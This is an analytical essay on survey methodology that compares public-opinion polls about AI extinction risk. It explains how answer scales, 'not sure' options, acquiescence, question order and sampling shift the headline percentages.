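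The other pair concerns President Trump's handling of AI in September 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved in the AP-NORC poll. *Trump and AI* (2026), a web poll of 1,007 likely voters two weeks earlier, found that 52% disapproved, 19% approved and 29% were not sure. Leaving out the unsure voters raises the 52% to 73%, above AP-NORC's 67%. The web poll would have matched the 67% if about half of the unsure voters had disapproved, a smaller share than among those who gave an opinion.

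People choose "not sure" for reasons besides knowing too little. In *Trump and AI*, just 2% were unsure about Trump's performance as president. On AI policy, 42% of Republicans were unsure, the highest share, compared with 10% of Democrats. Some of those Republicans may have disliked the policy but preferred not to criticise a president they support. Similarly, someone who is unsure about extinction could have never thought about it, or could have thought about it a great deal and still be undecided.

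The Quinnipiac University Poll's interviewers don't appear to offer "not sure", so respondents have to volunteer it. Only about 2% did so on the question about human survival. But in the same telephone poll, 13% gave no opinion on whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives, and 12% gave none on whether AI agents or human misuse worried them more. Evidently people will volunteer uncertainty when a question makes them choose between opposites. A scale of concern has mild answers, so someone who doesn't know what to think can settle for "somewhat concerned".

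If YouGov's *AI* (2026), the spring survey, had offered no "not sure" option, its result would have been between 45%, if none of the unsure had chosen a concerned answer, and 63%, if all of them had. Leaving out the option could therefore explain a large part of a gap with a telephone poll, but even 63% is ten points below Quinnipiac's September figure.

### Middle options and lopsided scales

A middle option such as "neither agree nor disagree" draws people away from both sides. King's College London (2026) asked 2,000 people in the UK in April whether they agreed with seven statements about AI, and between 25% and 34% chose the middle option on each. On "I am afraid of AI", 41% agreed, 28% disagreed and 28% chose the middle option. Among those who took a side, 59% were afraid. A newspaper could therefore defend reporting either that a minority of the British fear AI or that most do.

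American polls show the same effect. In spring 2026, 28% of YouGov's respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on their own life, 31% a positive one and 28% neither. Quinnipiac's question about daily life had no middle option, and 53% expected more harm than good in September, little changed from March. The 25-point gap shrinks by roughly half, to 47% against 61%, when only people who took a side are counted.

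The usual questions about AI catastrophe have no neutral answer, so people with no strong view must choose one of the milder ones. On YouGov's scale they can choose "somewhat concerned", which counts towards the headline figure, or "not very concerned", which doesn't. On Politico's scale the obvious choice for them is "moderate", which Politico counted towards its headline.

A scale is unbalanced if more of its options count as fear than as no fear. When YouGov asked whether AI would develop consciousness, it offered three versions of yes ("already have", "definitely will happen" and "probably will happen") and two of no. Yes got 40% and no got 33%. Someone choosing at random among those five answers would have said yes 60% of the time.

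Lopsided options probably distort the results more through people who answer honestly. A man who is slightly uneasy about AI can accurately choose "not very concerned" if the scale includes it, and he won't be counted in the headline figure. On the AI Policy Institute's 2023 scale, which had only one answer for the unconcerned, he may well choose "somewhat concerned". People like him could account for much of the gap between the institute's figure and Monmouth's.

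YouGov's spring poll gives an idea of how large this effect could be. If YouGov had not offered "not very concerned", and the 22% who chose it had all picked "somewhat concerned" instead, the headline would have been 67% rather than 45%. Leaving out the unsure as well would have made it 81%. These are upper limits because not everyone would have moved up, but they show how the headline could rise without any change in people's beliefs.

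### Agreeing with a statement

Pollsters sometimes read out a claim and ask whether people agree. This format invites acquiescence, which also seemed to affect Yahoo/YouGov's list of predictions. To measure it, a pollster can give half a sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose a share *y* of people agree with anything, and a share *p* of the rest sincerely agree with the statement while the others sincerely reject it. Then

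agreement with the statement = (1 − *y*)*p* + *y*

agreement with its opposite = (1 − *y*)(1 − *p*) + *y*.

The two add up to 1 + *y*, so any excess over 100% is the share who agree with anything.

Two YouGov surveys come close to such an experiment on AI. In October 2025, 61% of Yahoo/YouGov's respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. In spring 2026, 54% told YouGov that AI would probably become more intelligent than people or already was. These figures add up to 115%, so if opinion was the same in both samples, at least 15% of people would have said yes to both claims. Leaving out the 19% who were unsure in the spring raises the estimate to 28%. This is a rough test, because the surveys were five months apart and the spring question had an unbalanced scale of its own.

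Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, affects how to read the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, in which 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk and 26% disagreed. If 10% of people agree with anything, sincere agreement among the other 90% is (59 − 10)/90, or 54%, and disagreement is 29%. If 28% of people do, sincere agreement falls to 43%, which is no longer a majority, and disagreement rises to 36%. Agreement would lose its lead only if at least 33% of the sample had agreed automatically.

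That many automatic answers is unlikely, because someone who agrees with everything must also agree with the least popular statement in a survey. King's College London found that only 24% agreed that AI is positive for humanity, so at most 24% of that British sample could have agreed with everything. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) gives a looser limit of 35.6% for Americans, the share who agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI given its potential benefits. More people sincerely agreed with the Center for AI Safety than disagreed, though those who sincerely agreed were perhaps not a majority.

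The same correction applies to Ipsos's 2023 poll for Reuters, in which 61% agreed with a statement about humankind's future. If 10% of respondents agreed automatically, the sincere figure would be 57%.

### Why a priority is not a fear

Even sincere agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement wouldn't measure how many people are afraid. People can want protection from a remote danger without worrying much about it, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance.

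Disagreement is no better as a measure of how many people are unworried. Rethink Priorities put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. Among the 31.2% who disagreed, 36% mentioned other priorities, 23.4% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction and 21.6% thought that AI wasn't a threat yet (some gave more than one reason). So only about 7% of the whole sample disagreed because they didn't believe AI would cause extinction. Many of the others objected to the comparison, including one who wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad", an answer that someone could give and still be worried.

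Among people who disagreed with the statement, 43.3% of younger respondents mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older ones, and climate change came up often. Comparing age groups on this statement would therefore partly measure how much each group worries about the climate.

The word "priority" also covers very different levels of commitment. Respondents can agree that a risk should be a priority "alongside" others without giving up any other priority, because the list has no limit. In the poll that Jain reported, voters could name only two top issues, and 6% chose AI.

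People may want action on AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Engagious (2026), which tested political messages about AI, found that respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The Express Tribune reports that 48% of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI was good enough and wanted development paused to reduce risks. Only 37% saw the risk to humanity as significant or almost certain, so at least 11% of the sample wanted a pause without seeing the danger as that serious.

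### Counting only the strongest answers

If loose cut-offs are what separates the polls, they should agree better on their strongest answer alone.

| Poll | Headline net | Strongest answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept 2026 | 73% | 38% very concerned |
| Public First for Politico, in The Express Tribune, Sept 2026 | 63% | 17% almost certain |
| Monmouth, Jan 2023 | 55% | 25% very worried |
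| Yahoo/YouGov, Oct 2025 | 53% | 20% very likely |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | 45% | 18% very concerned |
| YouGov, Nov 2023 | 43% | 18% very concerned |
| YouGov, "a technology", Feb–March 2026 | 41% | 14% very concerned |
| YouGov, March 2025 | 37% | 14% very concerned |

Politico, Yahoo/YouGov and YouGov's spring survey all asked about AI ending or destroying humanity, and their headline figures are up to 18 points apart. The shares choosing the strongest answer are within three points of one another, which is about the margin of error on YouGov's 18%. Politico has the highest headline figure but the lowest share in the top category. Small percentages tend to lie closer together than large ones, but that wouldn't explain why Politico moves from highest to lowest.

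The shares answering "almost certain", "very likely" and "very concerned" are each around a fifth, but these answers mean different things and the agreement may be partly luck, so it doesn't establish that a fifth of Americans are deeply afraid. The top category is also more exposed to careless answers, because it usually comes first. If 8% of YouGov's spring sample had clicked the first option without reading, the true share of very concerned people would be 11% instead of 18%. The same correction would lower the net figure for concern only from 45% to 40%.

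Quinnipiac doesn't fit the pattern. Its figure is 28 points higher than the one in YouGov's spring survey, or 1.6 times as large. Counting only "very concerned" narrows the gap to 20 points but makes Quinnipiac's figure more than twice YouGov's. YouGov's spring survey came before the September warnings, which may account for some of the difference. The cut-off can't explain the rest, since both pollsters used the label "very concerned" and included two of their four levels of concern in the net figure.

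Quinnipiac's respondents may have been thinking of AI's dangers more broadly. In March, 38% said they were very concerned about AI in general, and six months later the same share said so about human survival. YouGov's respondents distinguished much more sharply between extinction and other harms. In the spring, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 45% about the replacement of jobs and 44% about AI creating harmful weapons, but only 18% about the end of the human race. Including those who were "somewhat concerned", the figure for weapons was 72%, almost the same as Quinnipiac's for a potential threat to human survival.

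## Do earlier questions and listed comparisons change the answers?

In spring 2026, YouGov asked respondents about deepfakes, lost jobs and AI weapons before asking them about the end of the human race. The earlier questions may have affected how they answered the later one. Pollsters call this a context effect, which occurs when something a survey asks or tells respondents before a question changes their answers to it.

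Context effects can raise or lower people's stated concern about AI. A question that mentions terrible risks may bring them to mind and make people more worried when they answer the next one. But AI can seem less alarming after several questions about nuclear war. People also like to be consistent, so someone who has just supported a halt to AI development may feel she ought to sound concerned.

### Two surveys in April 2023

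The best direct evidence comes from two surveys that YouGov ran about a week apart. The first asked only three questions, in this order: whether AI would overtake human intelligence, whether people supported a six-month pause in some AI development, and how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. The pause question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity".

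The poll drew criticism on social media and in the press, and YouGov redesigned it.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3 April 2023 | 7–11 April 2023 |
| Respondents | 20,810 adults | 1,000 adult citizens |
| Earlier questions | AI overtaking human intelligence; a pause, with the "profound risks" quotation | Human extinction from any cause; how likely AI was to cause it |
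| Causes of extinction covered | AI | AI and eight others |
| Could people call AI extinction "impossible"? | No | Yes, and they then skipped the question about concern |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 46% | 46% |

The matching results suggest that the quotation about profound risks had little effect. If it had led an extra 15% of respondents to say they were concerned, removing it should have lowered the figure to about 31%. YouGov adds that Conjointly, another survey company, got similar results with the same question.

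But YouGov didn't assign people at random to one version or the other, and it changed several things at once, so changes with opposite effects could have cancelled out. Suppose 38% of people would be concerned without any lead-in, and the quotation in the first survey raised that by eight points. The second survey left out the quotation but began by asking how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, which could also have added eight points. Both surveys would then have reported 46%.

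The chance to answer "impossible" probably mattered less. Ten percent gave that answer, and most of them would presumably have said they were "not at all concerned" anyway. (YouGov kept them in the total. Among people who did get the question about concern, 51% were concerned.)

The answers about a pause give some reason to take the idea of cancelling effects seriously. YouGov repeated its original pause question, word for word, with about a third of the second sample, but asked it after the questions on extinction. Support fell from 69% to 61%, and opposition rose from 13% to 19%. The fall in support is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. YouGov noted that the first survey came soon after the open letter, so perhaps alarm was fading as the letter left the news. In that case concern about extinction should have fallen too, and something in the second survey may have kept it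 up. Or the question's new position may have lowered support, because a pause in AI research could seem less urgent to people who had just been thinking about nuclear war.

Still, eight points is small compared with the 46-point gap between The Argument and Quinnipiac. Lead-ins could explain most of that gap only if the hidden effects in April 2023 were several times larger than the change in support for a pause and canceled each other out almost exactly.

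### Arguments for and against a pause

YouGov's second survey included one randomized experiment. A commenter on *New survey*, a forum post about the first poll, had objected that the pause question mentioned 1,000 supporters and no opponents. YouGov tested whether this mattered by giving each respondent one of three wordings. The table also includes the first survey and a Rethink Priorities poll from the same month.

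| Survey | What the question told people | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first survey | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second survey | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second survey | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second survey | The letter, its fears and a reply from critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | "Some" technology leaders for a pause, others against | 51% | 25% |

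YouGov reasonably concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested, but the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. With about 333 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is nearly eight points, even before allowing for weighting. Mentioning the letter and its fears could therefore have raised support by ten points or had no effect.

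This result may also not apply to other polls, because all three groups had just answered a series of questions about human extinction. A phrase like "profound risks" adds little new information after those questions, but it might matter more to someone hearing about the dangers of AI for the first time. In the first survey, YouGov (2023) found that 41% strongly supported a pause after reading the letter's warning, but nobody asked a comparable group the question without the warning.

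Rethink Priorities designed its wording to be more neutral and got the lowest support. It also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose. Among people who took a side, support was 67% in its poll and 75% in YouGov's version with arguments from both sides, so the neutral option doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

How a poll describes AI may also affect the answers. Monmouth's January 2023 poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". Only 9% of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% expected more harm, and 46% expected equal amounts. Three months later, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of Americans expected more good and 31% more harm. Elsey and Moss suggested that Monmouth's description could have made people imagine hostile machines, although the Rethink Priorities question also offered more answers on either side of the middle. The same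 Monmouth poll found that 55% were worried about a threat to the existence of the human race, and the description may have raised that figure too.

### A named cause can be more worrying than extinction itself

Early in the second survey, before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% said they were concerned. But five of the nine causes it then named drew more concern than that, from 66% for nuclear weapons and world war down to 46% for AI.

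YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a general event that includes it. Extinction caused by AI can't be more probable than extinction from any cause, but "the end of the human race" is abstract and harder to picture than the missiles and ruined cities that "nuclear weapons" brings to mind.

The effect is larger than it appears from the 43% and 46%. Only 17% of respondents were unconcerned about all nine causes, so 83% were at least somewhat concerned about one or more. So at least 40% of the sample were concerned about a specific cause of human extinction but had not said they were concerned about extinction itself. A journalist could have used this survey to report that either 43% or 83% of Americans fear human extinction.

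These answers could have other explanations. Concern is not the same as probability, and someone could reasonably dread a nuclear war more than a quiet extinction in the distant future. People also had nine chances to express concern about a named cause and only one to express it about extinction in general. Because the general question came first, respondents may have become more concerned as they worked through the list. YouGov could have checked this by asking half the sample the general question at the end. For AI, the difference is only three points, too small to show much.

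Nearly all polls about AI catastrophe name AI in the question, which supplies a cause that respondents might not have thought of. Because of the conjunction effect, this probably raises the results somewhat, but it does so in both The Argument's poll and Quinnipiac's, so it can't explain much of the difference between them.

### When threats have to compete

Someone who is somewhat concerned about nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI can report each concern in a survey like YouGov's, but she can name only one of them if a pollster asks for the single most likely cause of human extinction.

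In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to choose a single cause. It recruited respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and used a statistical model to project their answers to the whole adult population. It estimated that 4% of Americans would name AI, the lowest share among the five specific threats on its list. In August 2025, YouGov offered a longer list and let people choose up to three causes, and 16% included AI. The table compares these results with the levels of concern in YouGov's second survey of April 2023. Rethink's figures for climate change and asteroids come from a reader's comment under its report.

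| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned (YouGov, April 2023) | Among up to three likeliest (YouGov, August 2025) | Single likeliest (Rethink Priorities, April 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or war | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% | 8% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% | 27% |
| AI | 46% | 16% | 4% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% | 9% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% | – |

All the figures fall as the choice gets narrower, but some fall much further than others. The figure for nuclear war mostly holds up because it is many people's first choice. The figure for an alien invasion loses almost all of its value, which suggests that few of the people who said they were concerned about one took it very seriously. AI is in between, with about a third as many people choosing it from the 2025 list as were concerned about it in 2023.

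Competition among the listed causes explains only part of the decline. Respondents chose the causes they thought most likely from the lists, and AI ranked lower on likelihood than on concern even when YouGov asked about each cause separately. Opinion could also have changed between 2023 and 2025, although YouGov still found 43% concerned about AI when it asked its regular question in June 2025, two months before the pick-list.

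People who choose another threat may still take AI seriously. In the Rethink poll, 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within fifty years, so at least 18% of the population held that view without naming AI as the most likely cause. One of the researchers noted in the comments that many people could rank AI second, which a single-answer question wouldn't show. The researcher also suspected that some people chose the threat their political side was supposed to worry about. Democrats chose climate change far more often than Republicans did, as on YouGov's list. An estimated 6% of Republicans named AI, compared with 3% of Democrats.

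A ranking can therefore change because people's views of something else have changed. If a new pandemic began tomorrow, the share choosing AI from YouGov's list would probably drop, even if everyone feared AI as much as before. That share was about 17% in 2023 and hardly changed over the next two years.

The age gap from the question about concern still appears when people choose from the list. Among adults under 30, 21% chose AI, compared with 11% of those 65 or over, about the same two-to-one ratio as in April 2023. Low figures for AI are also common outside the United States. When YouGov gave the same list to people in nine Western countries, 9% to 16% in each country chose AI and 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. Americans were at the top of the range for AI.

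Lists like these can show whether people see AI as one of the main threats to humanity, but unlike polls about concern, they can't show how many people fear it. The same limit applies to the issue ranking in Jain and to the Quinnipiac University Poll's question about whether AI agents or human misuse worried people more.

### What people say without a list

A pollster can avoid suggesting AI by asking an open question. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, asks people to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers, but not someone who writes only "technology".

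The share who mentioned AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The organisation recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, so the margin of error on the 24% is about five points. The latest rise of nine points is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of that size, but the three-point rise before it is not.

The Observatory calls its method rough. Some respondents didn't take the questions seriously, and some contradicted themselves, so it puts more weight on the trend than on the 24%. Prolific's users also spend a lot of time online and may hear more about AI than most Americans. Unlike Rethink Priorities, the Observatory doesn't describe using a model to correct for such differences.

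The Observatory's 24% is higher than YouGov's 16%, though one might expect fewer people to think of AI unaided than to choose it from a list. The difference in recruitment could explain this, and so could the format. YouGov's respondents averaged about two causes each, while the Observatory asked for three, and a person struggling to think of a third may well write down AI. YouGov's list also offered ten other causes, including some that wouldn't occur to many people, such as the death of the world's bees.

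Critics of the Observatory's survey objected that a person could know all about the risk from AI and still consider three other events more likely. The survey report replies that few people have three other serious worries about human extinction. That is plausible for most people, though YouGov's results suggest that three are easy to find, since nuclear war, climate change and pandemics each ranked above AI.

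The open question, though flawed, helps to interpret the polls on concern. Roughly half of Americans say they are concerned about AI ending the human race when a pollster asks about it, but only about a quarter of the Observatory's respondents mentioned AI when asked what might cause human extinction. Many of those who say they are concerned probably recognise the danger when they hear it described but wouldn't have brought it up themselves.

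### Questionnaires from advocacy groups

Advocacy groups have a stake in the results of their polls, and some of their questionnaires include many arguments. Two recent questionnaires are useful because their full wording is public. Neither included a question about human extinction, so they can only show how much question order and comparisons affect opinions about AI in general.

In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked thirteen other questions about AI before asking about excitement and concern. In those questions, it mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear attacks. It also asked whether people agreed that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. Eighty-four percent agreed, but anyone who wanted Congress to act and doubted that the risk was serious had no way to say so.

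Even after the institute's long series of earlier questions, the share who were more concerned than excited was only four points higher than in Pew's survey the same month, which didn't ask those questions first. The samples and answer options differed, but if the earlier questions had a large effect, the gap should have been larger. This fits the results of YouGov's two surveys in April 2023.

The alternative offered made a much bigger difference. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports how the same voters responded to a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems, and to a ban on new data centres in their community, when each was paired with different alternatives.

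| Proposal | Support when the alternative was no AI rules | Support when the alternative was AI guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 63% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | 57% | 38% |

Support for the ban on more powerful AI differed by 42 points between the two pairings, although the wording of each ban was essentially the same both times. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. A voter who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no rules least will choose the ban over no rules but reject it when the alternative is guardrails. The institute published both figures, and an advocate could quote either as the share of voters who want a ban.

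The institute also says that support for oversight holds up when the wording changes, because it ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions. Its report describes the central questions as presenting regulation along with the counterargument. Several do, including the one that produced the 59%, which warned that testing could slow American AI development. But the question that produced the 78% included no argument against guardrails. It described them as preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, and the alternative was a system in which users bear all responsibility for illegal activity. That was one of the easiest comparisons for oversight, though a majority supported oversight in every version.

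The second questionnaire, *AI Principles* (2026), was a web poll of 1,004 likely voters, conducted in February for the Future of Life Institute. Its AI questions began with six pairs of statements. The statement favouring limits on AI came first in every pair, so anyone who habitually picked the first answer would have added to support for limits. Respondents then rated 34 principles, nearly all of which also called for limits or duties.

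One of the principles appeared twice, which shows how much the position of a question mattered. Early in the list, 83% agreed that AI companies must describe their systems' capabilities and limitations honestly, and 1% strongly disagreed. Near the end, 76% agreed with the same statement and 8% strongly disagreed. So many voters are unlikely to have changed their minds within a few minutes. Strong disagreement was between 1% and 4% on each of the first seven principles and between 6% and 10% on each of the last twenty-one, so some respondents had probably stopped reading. If they saw the items in the published order, fatigue alone was enough to move a result by seven points.

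Fatigue could also have lowered or raised YouGov's spring 2026 figure for extinction, depending on which answers tired people chose.

The same poll shows how comparison changes the apparent strength of support. One principle would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and the public strongly supports it. When voters considered this principle alone, 69% agreed with it. When they chose which of two principles they supported more, it scored 43%. That figure appears to be the share of pairings it won, since the scores for all 33 principles average almost exactly half. The 43% means that voters usually preferred the other principle, not that support fell. The principles that won most often were about keeping humans in control and protecting children.

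### How firm are these opinions?

Wording and context have more influence on people who don't have a settled view. Rethink Priorities raised this concern in 2023, when it called for more work to make sure that AI polls measure meaningful attitudes and not "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot when asked.

Interviewing the same people twice helps tell the two apart. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this with the 1,241 adults who took part in both of its 2026 surveys. It reports the correlation between their first and second answers, which would be 1 if everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the first answers did not help predict the second.

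| Question | Correlation between the two interviews |
|---|---|
| How often the person uses AI | 0.66 |
| Expected impact of AI on the country | 0.64 |
| How much the person has heard about AI | 0.56 |
| Support for new data centres nearby | 0.55 |

These correlations are moderate. People weren't answering at random, but many gave a different answer four months later. Some of that was real change. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the two waves, and Annenberg found a similar rise of 12.5 points among people who took part in both. But if everyone had shifted equally, the correlation wouldn't be lower, so people must also have changed their answers by different amounts or in different directions.

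None of the four questions was about extinction. To see what stability of this kind would mean for a poll on AI catastrophe, suppose that a share *p* of people are concerned in each of two interviews and that the correlation between being concerned the first time and the second is *r*. The share who are concerned both times is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

With YouGov's 45% and a correlation of 0.6, about 35% of people would be concerned in both interviews, 10% only in the first, and 10% only in the second. The total would be 45% both times, but a fifth of the sample would have changed their answer. A national figure can therefore hold steady, as it did at 46% in both of YouGov's April 2023 surveys, even if many individuals are uncertain.

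Views on extinction could well be less stable than this. People know roughly how often they use AI, and many have heard arguments about a data centre near their home, but few had much reason to form an opinion on human extinction before the warnings of September 2026. Those warnings may have made opinions firmer, but Annenberg finished its second round of interviews in July, too early to find out.

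## Which estimates deserve most weight, and for what?

A poll result is the sum of several parts:

result = opinion at that date + recruitment effect + wording effect + scale effect + context effect + chance.

"Opinion at that date" needs a definition, since the share of people who fear AI depends on the question. One solution is to choose a reference question, such as YouGov's on the end of the human race, and define opinion as the share of all adults who would say they were concerned if YouGov interviewed them all. YouGov's wording, scale and context effects are then zero by definition. For any other poll, the wording effect is how many points higher or lower the share would be if the same adults answered that poll's question. Quinnipiac's question about a potential threat to survival has a different true answer from YouGov's but may be just as good, so its wording effect isn't a mistake.

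Two polls taken at the same time measure the same public opinion, so any gap between them comes from method or chance. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll figure of 73% was 18 to 25 points above the estimate for YouGov. Differences in recruitment, wording, scale, context and chance must together account for that gap, but we can't tell from the gap alone how much each contributed. Telephone sampling could have added 15 points or none, with the other differences making up the rest. Interviewing more people would reduce only the part due to chance. And because each pollster usually asks only its own question, its house effect can't be separated from the effect of its wording.

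### Two polls can't settle it, but four can

Suppose one pollster telephones a random sample and finds that 70% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Another uses an opt-in panel and finds that 45% are concerned that AI will end the human race. The difference in samples might account for 20 points of the 25-point gap and the difference in wording for 5, or the reverse. The first poll's wording could even raise its result by 30 points while its telephone sample lowers it by 5.

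Now suppose that each pollster splits its sample in half at random and gives each half one of the two wordings.

| | "Could threaten human survival" | "Will end the human race" | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone sample | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
| Opt-in panel | 63% | 45% | 18 points |
| Effect of sample | 7 points | 7 points | |

Each row holds the sample constant and varies the wording, and each column does the reverse. Wording therefore accounts for 18 points of the 25-point gap, and sampling for the other 7.

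Real effects may not simply add. If 60% of the telephone sample had been concerned about the end of the human race, instead of 52%, the wording would make a difference of 10 points by telephone and 18 on the panel. The sample would make a difference of 7 points with one wording and 15 with the other. No single split of the 25 points would then be correct, though the averages (14 for wording, 11 for the sample) would be a fair summary. The original two polls alone could not have shown that the effects depended on each other.

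The experiment is affordable. With 1,000 people in each of the four groups, and weights as uneven as YouGov's, the margin of error is about four points on each average effect and about eight points on the difference between the two wording effects. The pollsters could therefore only just detect a difference between wording effects of 10 and 18 points.

Rethink Priorities came close to such a test in April 2023, when it set out to replicate a YouGov poll "conceptually" with a different sample. But it also reworded the question about pausing AI research, so the gap between its result and YouGov's again mixes the effects of sample and wording.

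### How election forecasters estimate house effects

Election forecasters start from much the same equation, and they can solve it by using the actual election result. Jackman, in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, tracked the 2004 Australian federal election using 66 polls from five organisations, with over 72,000 interviews. In the model, a poll's expected result is the true support for the governing Coalition on that day plus a fixed house effect for the pollster. True support could drift a little from day to day, but on election day it had to equal the actual vote, 52.74%. This constraint let Jackman estimate each pollster's house effect. An internet poll of volunteers had understated Coalition support by 5.7 points on average and a mostly face-to-face pollster by 4.9, while Galaxy, a telephone pollster, was almost exactly right.

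Without the election result, Jackman's model cannot separate true support from house effects, the pollsters' consistent errors. Raising true support by three points every day and lowering every house effect by three would fit the polls just as well. Before the election, Jackman got around this by assuming that house effects averaged zero. The result showed that they averaged nearly three points against the Coalition.

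No vote or census will ever measure how many Americans fear AI catastrophe, so anyone comparing AI polls will always be in the position Jackman was in before election day, with no result to check them against.

Forecasters can still compare pollsters with one another. Silver Bulletin, a site that averages American political polls, measures how far each firm's results differ from those of other firms asking the same question, and removes part of the difference. It removes nearly all of it for firms that ask very often, but only a small fraction for a firm that has asked once or twice. It adjusts results towards an average that gives more weight to firms with better records on accuracy and transparency. This method doesn't apply to Quinnipiac's 73% and The Argument's 27%, because the two pollsters asked different questions. Even if they had asked the same one, it would barely adjust either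 figure, since each is a single reading.

Few pollsters ask the same question about extinction. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a collection of 1,785 questions grouped by meaning, has three questions from two organisations on concern about extinction, and five from three organisations on the risk of it. Election modellers have far more data. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) describes a model with separate terms for the pollster, for telephone or internet interviewing, for registered or likely voters, and for supporters of one party being more willing to respond. Estimating so many terms takes many polls that ask the same question and differ in everything else.

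Election research gives a sense of how far polls go wrong when they ask the same question. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level US races between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins implied. Polls of the same race also tended to miss in the same direction, by about two points on average.

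Doubling the margin of error doesn't work for every poll. A reader of *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the paper, objected that bias doesn't shrink as samples grow, so doubling would understate the error in very large opt-in polls. Andrew Gelman, one of the paper's authors, agreed that it isn't a general rule. For YouGov's 20,810 interviews in early April 2023, doubling the simple margin gives ±1.4 points, while Pew found an average error of 5.8 points in opt-in samples.

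### What should count in a poll's favour

Readers need the exact question, and the questions asked before it, to know what a percentage refers to. The Quinnipiac University Poll says it is a charter member of the American Association for Public Opinion Research's transparency programme. The Annenberg Public Policy Center publishes every answer category for both of its 2026 waves side by side. The Argument offers its full breakdowns to paying subscribers, Jain notes.

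The sample should be random, or come from a pollster whose volunteer samples have matched known facts before. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, goes further and leaves opt-in polls out of a comparison of attitudes to AI, because volunteers can produce very biased results. That works for general attitudes, where Roser could choose among several good random samples. Among 2026 polls on human survival, it would leave only Quinnipiac's, whose question names one of the vaguest outcomes. Wording and answer options seem to affect AI results more than recruitment does, so a clear question put to volunteers can be better evidence about extinction than a vague one put to a random sample.

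The question should name one outcome that people will understand the same way, and the scale should have as many unworried answers as worried ones. Repeating the question helps because errors that stay the same cancel out when a pollster compares its own results.

Sponsorship matters too, though perhaps less than readers think. In its averages of polls on voting for Congress, Silver Bulletin initially assumes that a partisan poll favours its sponsor's side by about 1.7 points, then changes that figure if the evidence warrants it. Nobody has made a similar estimate for groups that campaign on AI. A sponsor can shift the result much more by choosing the question, as the AI Policy Institute's two very different results on a temporary ban showed. Silver Bulletin also rejects polls that give voters leading information about the candidates before asking for their choice, which is a sensible rule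 for AI polls as well.

The table applies these criteria to the main polls of 2025 and 2026, apart from disclosure. A dash means that the detail is unknown.

| Poll | Sample | Outcome | Answers | Repeated | Sponsor | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, regular question | Opt-in panel | Clear | Balanced, with "not sure" | Since 2023 | None | Worry about extinction; change |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept 2026 | Random telephone | Broad | Balanced | No | University | Worry about a possible threat |
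| Public First for Politico, in The Express Tribune, Sept 2026 | Online | Fairly clear | Three levels counted as risk | No | News outlet | How large people think the risk is |
| The Argument, in Jain, May–June 2026 | – | Clear | – | No | Magazine | Belief that extinction is likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov, Oct 2025 | Opt-in panel | Fairly clear | No "not sure" | No | News outlet | A loose upper figure for likelihood |
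| Future of Life Institute, Oct 2025 | – | Broad | – | – | Advocacy group | Views of AI without safeguards |
| YouGov, list of causes, Aug 2025 | Opt-in panel | Clear | Up to three causes | Since 2023 | None | Ranking AI among threats |

YouGov's regular question deserves the most weight as a measure of worry about extinction itself. Quinnipiac's question is better for estimating how many people are uneasy about a danger they may consider remote, and its poll has the advantage of a random sample. Neither question can be used to check the other until someone asks the same people both.

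The evidence on likelihood is the weakest. The Argument's 27% deserves more weight than Yahoo/YouGov's 53%, because many people in the Yahoo/YouGov survey also rated contradictory predictions as likely. But the 27% comes from one survey of registered voters. The polls that asked for a percentage would be the best guide, but they date from 2023 or earlier. A new poll of that kind would help more than another poll on concern.

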